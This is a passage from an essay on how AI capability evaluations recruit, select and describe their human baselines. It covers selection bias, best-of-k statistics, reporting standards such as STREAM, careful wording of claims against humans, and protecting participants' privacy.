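Neither correction works well when people stop early. If the two unsuccessful people had given up after one hour, the evaluator would know only that they needed more than an hour. Counting them as one-hour results would reduce the average to 2.3 hours, a valid but useless lower bound. This would have been a problem for METR, whose pay scheme encouraged people to give up early.

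Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for counting only successes. Using the failures properly would mean estimating how the chance of success rises with time on each task, which would take many more attempts than they had. There were 286 successes, about four for each HCAST task that had any. They also wanted to exclude failures with causes that don't apply to AI models, such as boredom, interruptions or a lack of expertise.

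The practical reason is hard to dispute. The principled reason is convincing for attempts that fail because of boredom or interruptions, but less convincing for those that fail because of a lack of expertise. If a baseliner who meets the evaluator's requirements can't do a task, the failure is evidence of how hard the task is for people with those qualifications. Excluding that attempt narrows the reference group from qualified people to qualified people who succeed.

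Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the filter leads them to underestimate how long tasks take and therefore how capable AI models are. They expect the largest effect on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the human attempts succeeded. Newer models' results depend more on long tasks, so the researchers may also be underestimating the pace of progress. Hiring contractors who don't know the code has the opposite effect, making tasks look longer, but there is no reason to expect the two biases to be the same size.

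### Keeping the best of several attempts

Keeping only the best of *k* attempts also strengthens the human baseline. If the attempts are independent and come from the same group, the size of the effect is easy to calculate. The best attempt falls below a given percentile only if all *k* attempts do. For a percentile *p*, written as a fraction, the probability of this is $p^k$. Setting it to one half gives the typical (median) position of the best attempt:

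$$p = 0.5^{1/k}$$

The last column below shows the corresponding score on an invented test where results follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

| Attempts | Typical percentile of the best | Typical best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50th | 50 |
| 2 | 71st | 55 |
| 3 | 79th | 58 |
| 4 | 84th | 60 |
| 5 | 87th | 61 |

In PaperBench, three people attempted each paper, but Starace and colleagues let only the leader after the first week continue. Someone in second place at that point might have been ahead after four weeks. If all three had finished, the best score would typically have been at the 79th percentile of participants. If first-week and final scores had a correlation of 0.5, the first-week leader would typically finish at around the 66th percentile. The published human score of 41.4% is therefore probably better than a typical participant would have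 achieved, but it may not be the best that the three people on each paper could have done.

Jaffe and Sherburn took the best of two or more human runs on each TasteVal task, three on average, as the baseline. More runs make the baseline more demanding. The best of two runs is typically at the 71st percentile, and the best of four is at the 84th. The models' results, by contrast, are averages, and the models would look stronger against the median baseliner.

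This also affects the cost comparison. Jaffe and Sherburn note that a run by Claude Opus 5.5 costs about a thirtieth as much as a human run. That is correct for single runs, but the human score they compare it with took three runs on average. The expert baseline cost about $27,000 per task, roughly 97 times as much as one model run. To get a comparable human result, an employer would have to give the same job to about three experts and use the best result, or know in advance which expert would do best.

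Knowing the winner in advance would help only if the winner had more skill, not just better luck. On the invented test above, the best of three people typically scores 58. If all the variation between people is skill, the winner should score about 58 again on a similar task. If everyone is equally skilled, the winner should fall back to 50. If the variation is half skill and half luck, the expected score is about 54. The evaluator can't distinguish between these cases with only one attempt per person. People would remember a task they had already done, so the evaluator would have to pay them to do a second task of the same kind.

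In a separate experiment on models, Jaffe and Sherburn ran a model several times, picked the run that scored best on one set of data, and reported that run's score on another set. This kept a run that happened to suit the first set from getting an inflated score. Evaluators could choose the best human attempt in the same way, which would remove luck in the scoring but not the luck of trying a good idea first.

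### Detecting and reducing selection

The easiest remedy is to keep a log of everyone the evaluator invites. For each person, it should record where the evaluator found them, the fee offered, whether they accepted, their reason if they declined, any tasks they turned down and, if they quit, how long they had worked. If most people who decline do so because of the AI ban, the missing people are probably heavy AI users, while if most decline because of money, they are more likely to be senior engineers.

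The reasons people give for declining don't show how well they would have done. An evaluator with money left could go back to five people who declined, offer them two or three times the original fee for one short task, and compare their results with those of the people who accepted the first time. A sample of five can reveal only a large difference, but that is the kind most likely to change the conclusion.

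Evaluators should keep every attempt, including failures, along with the time spent and the reason it ended. They can still use successes or the best result for the main comparison, but readers need the rest to calculate an alternative. They should also publish the spread. In the five-person example, "2, 4 and 8 hours, with two failures at 8" is barely longer than "4 hours" and shows much better how people did. For a best-of-three baseline, the evaluator can report how the model compares with the median person as well as the best.

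Evaluators can directly check whether the recruitment channel affects results by recruiting through two channels, such as personal contacts and an open advertisement. Both groups need the same tasks and conditions. In METR's second trial, for example, the results of returning and new developers differed by 14 percentage points, but the new developers also came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones, so the difference may have had nothing to do with how METR recruited them.

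This check is imprecise with small groups. If eight people from each channel do the same task, and their times vary about as much as those of the programmers in Prechelt's data, the ratio between the two groups' average times would have a margin of error of a factor of about 1.65 in either direction. Reducing that to 1.3 would take about 30 people per channel, more than most evaluators can afford. Agreement between the channels also wouldn't rule out a bias they share. If both groups get $100 an hour and neither can use AI, people who refuse those terms will be missing from both.

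## Describing the baseliners and wording the claim

A log of invitations, refusals and discarded attempts helps readers only if the evaluator publishes a summary of it. ML evaluators can take guidance on what to include from *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies, and think many of the same considerations apply to tests of AI self-improvement.

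### What a report should say about its people

To meet STREAM's minimum for a human baseline, a report must give the number of participants and their qualifications. If it calls them experts, it must also give their specific fields and their education or professional experience, because "expert" can mean many things. For full credit, it must briefly explain how the evaluators recruited them. Evaluators must also disclose anything about recruitment that probably biased the sample, such as drawing every expert from one research group. All of this must appear in the model report, even if another organisation collected the baseline and described it elsewhere.

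The standard includes sample text describing an imaginary group of 15 biologists and weapons experts. The text gives the number with doctorates in each subject and the group's range of experience. It also includes the group's limitations, which are that 13 of the 15 are based in the US and few have worked directly on weapons. Disclosing such limitations would be just as useful in ML. For example, a paper could state that "only three of our 15 baseliners have trained a model on more than 100 GPUs", which anyone applying the result to a frontier laboratory needs to know.

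STREAM doesn't explicitly ask how many candidates failed the screening, how many people refused to take part, or what kind of organisation the participants work for. All three can change a human baseline considerably, so a report on an ML evaluation should include them. Here is a full description for the invented evaluator who accepted 15 of 90 applicants:

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Number | 15 people made 18 attempts at six tasks |
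| Qualifications | All had trained a language model on several GPUs in the past year; 2 to 11 years of ML work, median 4 |
| Specialty | Training efficiency 6, training data 5, fine-tuning 4 |
| Employer type | Universities 7, other companies 5, frontier laboratories 3 |
| Recruitment route | Open advertisement 10, evaluators' contacts 5 |
| Screening | 90 applied and 15 passed; 32 of the 75 who failed did so on the work sample |
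| Relation to the authors | Two work with the evaluators, but neither saw the tasks beforehand |
| Assignment | Evaluators matched people to tasks by recent work; three people declined a task and took another |
| Refusals and exclusions | Of 40 people invited directly, 28 declined, 17 of them because of the ban on AI tools; two attempts unfinished, one excluded for using AI |

It is easy to forget to report how the baseliners are connected to the authors. A colleague of the people who built a benchmark may have heard what the scoring program rewards, and an employee of the company that made the model has an interest in the result. Neither connection has to disqualify a baseliner, but readers should be told about it so they can take it into account.

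### What published reports leave out

In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 101 papers that introduced benchmarks for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Only 49 had a human baseline, and 28 of those gave a human score without the number of participants, so at most 21 reported how many people took part. One paper stated a time limit, and one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues point out that the original studies may have been careful, but that nobody can tell from the papers.

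Their experiment shows how much the missing details can matter. On the same 960 questions, people who saw each image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question answered 67% correctly, while people who read the question first and took as long as they liked answered 81% correctly. Of 20 models, 13 beat the first score and only six beat the second.

Kang and colleagues also show that a proper account of exclusions can be short. In their online study, 188 people passed the recruitment platform's screening. Eight didn't consent, two had an eye condition and 25 couldn't calibrate their screens, so 153 started. The researchers rejected 33 for not finishing within 140 minutes and set aside 20 who belonged to a pilot, leaving 100. From this, a reader can see that the time limit removed more than a fifth of the people who started, and can ask whether slower people would have scored differently.

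Leaving out the human baseline can hide even more. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked three developers' reports against STREAM. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models on six tests. When Reed and colleagues added human expert scores from other papers, the model was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly level on the other three. One of the borrowed scores came from a harder version of the test, in which people had to pick every correct answer instead of just one. An evaluator who borrows a baseline therefore has to describe it as fully as a new one.

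### Two people per task in AppSci-Bench

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can build AI agents for businesses. The model interviews a simulated business user, explores the company's data, then writes and tests an agent for a job such as checking invoices. For the human baseline, two participants independently attempted each of the seven tasks. The researchers, who work at the company Uniphore, call the participants "human applied scientists" and compare their scores with the average of three successful builds by an agent running Claude Opus 4.8.

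| Task | Stronger human attempt | Weaker human attempt | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking invoices | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Summarising customer calls | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Reviewing documents for compliance | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Making slides | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Airline customer service | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Answering questions about sales data | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Bank customer service | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
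| Average | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

Srivastava and colleagues describe the working conditions well. Participants had a soft limit of four hours and the same access to the business user as the agent. They could use Claude Code, a programming assistant, with Opus 4.8, so the study compares people working with a model to an agent built on the same model. The researchers also report the two participants' average difficulty rating for each task and, for all but one attempt, the number of conversation turns with the business user.

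The account of the baseline contains much less about the participants. It leaves out their qualifications, their employers and how the researchers found them. The 14 attempts could have come from 14 people or from two. The researchers excluded "task authors", which could mean everyone who wrote any of the tasks or only the author of the task in question. The participants could also all be colleagues of the authors.

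This makes the result hard to interpret, because the agent falls between the stronger and weaker attempts on three of the seven tasks and on average. If the stronger attempts came from people who build such agents for a living and the weaker ones from recent graduates, the agent would look like a promising junior employee. If all the participants were experienced, the same scores would mostly show how much results vary among experienced people. One sentence about each participant's job would help readers choose between these interpretations.

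### Three phrases rewritten

The phrases in the left column have all appeared in published work. Each rewrite claims only what the sample supports.

| Published phrase | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|
| "top ML PhDs" | On three papers, the best of three attempts by people who held or were pursuing an ML doctorate averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, with AI assistants allowed. OpenAI's o1 averaged 26.6%. |
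| "expert baseline" | Across seven tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 used GPU time about 2.3 times as efficiently, on average, as the best of the two or more specialists who attempted each task. |
| "Kaggle Grandmaster level" | Agent K's scores would have ranked in the gold range in six of 65 Kaggle contests, none of which appears to award official medals. |

The first phrase comes from the summary of PaperBench. "Top" suggests that someone ranked ML doctorates and took the best. Starace and colleagues describe the baseline without saying how many candidates failed the screening, so a reader can't tell how selective it was. If "top" refers to the universities, it doesn't describe the eight people. "PhDs" also suggests that all eight had finished their doctorates, but some may still have been students. The rewrite leaves out the number eight because only the best attempt on each of the three papers counts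 towards the 41.4%, so at most three people produced that score.

TasteVal uses "expert baseline" to mean the best human attempt on each task. Jaffe and Sherburn define the term in their summary, but the definition is easily lost when other people quote the result. A reader who sees only "exceeds the expert baseline" will probably imagine a typical expert. Beating the best of several specialists is harder, so the more careful wording also makes the result more impressive. That wording includes "who attempted each task" because no one person attempted all of them.

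Rewording the claim can't supply facts that are missing from the paper. Jaffe and Sherburn list five organisations where their baseliners had recently worked, including OpenAI and the University of Oxford, but not how many came from each. Readers therefore can't tell whether one of the 24 came from a frontier laboratory or 15 did.

Agent K didn't have the official gold medals that the Grandmaster title requires. Adding "level" to the title doesn't help much, since readers will still picture the people who hold it. The rewrite replaces the title with a count that anyone can check.

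### From "beat these people" to "beats the profession"

The past tense in "the AI beat these people" describes something that happened, while the present tense in "the AI beats research engineers" makes the claim a prediction about people who never took the test. The table runs from the weakest claim to the strongest, and each claim also needs the evidence in the rows above it.

| Claim | Further evidence needed |
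|---|---|
| The AI beat these people on these tasks | All attempts by both sides, the same scoring, and any differences in conditions |
| The AI is better than these people at this kind of task | Several such tasks, chosen before anyone saw results, with each person attempting more than one and the AI attempting each repeatedly |
| The AI is better than most people in the recruitment pool | Enough people, chosen without regard to how well they were likely to do, and a record of who refused |
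| The AI is better than mid-career research engineers at this kind of task | A sample that resembles those engineers in seniority, specialty and employer, with a check on whether those who declined would have done better |
| The AI beats the profession at ML research | Tasks that cover the whole job, including choosing problems and running long projects, and researchers from every main specialty and type of employer, working with their usual tools and colleagues |

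Simple arithmetic shows how many people a claim about the recruitment pool requires. Suppose an AI would beat a share *q* of the pool on a task. If the evaluator picks *n* people at random, the AI beats all of them with probability $q^n$. The smallest share that is still consistent with a clean sweep, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$q = 0.05^{1/n}$$

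| People tested, all beaten | Smallest share of the pool the AI might beat |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 8 | 69% |
| 24 | 88% |
| 59 | 95% |

Making slides was the only AppSci-Bench task on which the agent outscored both people. Even if those two were a random sample of applied scientists, the agent might beat only 22% of applied scientists at that task. To claim that an AI is "better than most of the pool", an evaluator needs at least five people if the AI beats them all, or at least eight if one person beats the AI.

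The same reasoning applies when the AI loses. If two randomly chosen experts both beat a model, the model might still be better than up to 78% of the pool. A developer therefore needs as many experts to show that a model is below the level of a typical engineer as to show that it is above.

These figures assume random selection, which no recruiter of volunteers achieves. They also cover a single task and treat the AI's score as fixed. A real evaluation therefore needs more people than the table suggests, or a more modest claim. PaperBench, TasteVal and AppSci-Bench don't report how many people declined, so none of them can support a claim about its recruitment pool. TasteVal comes closest to showing that a model is better than a particular group of people at a kind of work, because it has eight varied tasks and six runs per model on each, although each baseliner attempted only one task.

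### Protecting the participants

Evaluators may object that such a full description could identify participants, because ML specialties are small. Many people in the field could probably name a kernel engineer with 12 years of experience who recently left a particular chip company. A researcher who took part in the evenings may not want their employer to know, and few experts would want others to know that an AI outperformed them.

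The objection is a good reason to be careful with four of the nine items: qualifications, specialty, employer type and relation to the authors. It hardly applies to the other five. A report can say that 75 of 90 applicants failed the screening, or that 17 people refused because of the AI ban, without identifying anyone.

Reporting a separate total for each of the four sensitive items solves much of the problem. The evaluator can report that three baseliners write kernels, five work at companies and four have more than ten years of experience, without revealing who belongs to more than one group. STREAM's sample text does this. If a category contains only one person, the evaluator can merge it with another category. When each task has two baseliners, as in AppSci-Bench, the description should cover all the tasks together, since colleagues might otherwise match a person to a score.

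Describing employers by type is also better than naming them. Naming OpenAI, as Jaffe and Sherburn do, lets the company know that at least one of its recent researchers took part, but readers learn little unless they also know how many did. "Six of 24 had worked at a frontier laboratory in the past two years" would be more informative and expose participants less.

If even totals reveal too much, an outsider can check the details. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give sensitive information to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. Their recommendation was meant for dangerous information, but it would work for CVs too. The body could confirm that every baseliner met the written requirement and that none worked for the model's developer.

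Some participants don't mind being named. Starace and colleagues thank all eight of their baseliners by name, without linking them to particular attempts, so readers can look up their publications. Before the test begins, evaluators should ask each person what they may publish about that person, and include the answer in the consent form. A description of these arrangements would fit under the item on ethics oversight and safeguards for human participants in *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a newer template for reporting AI evaluations.
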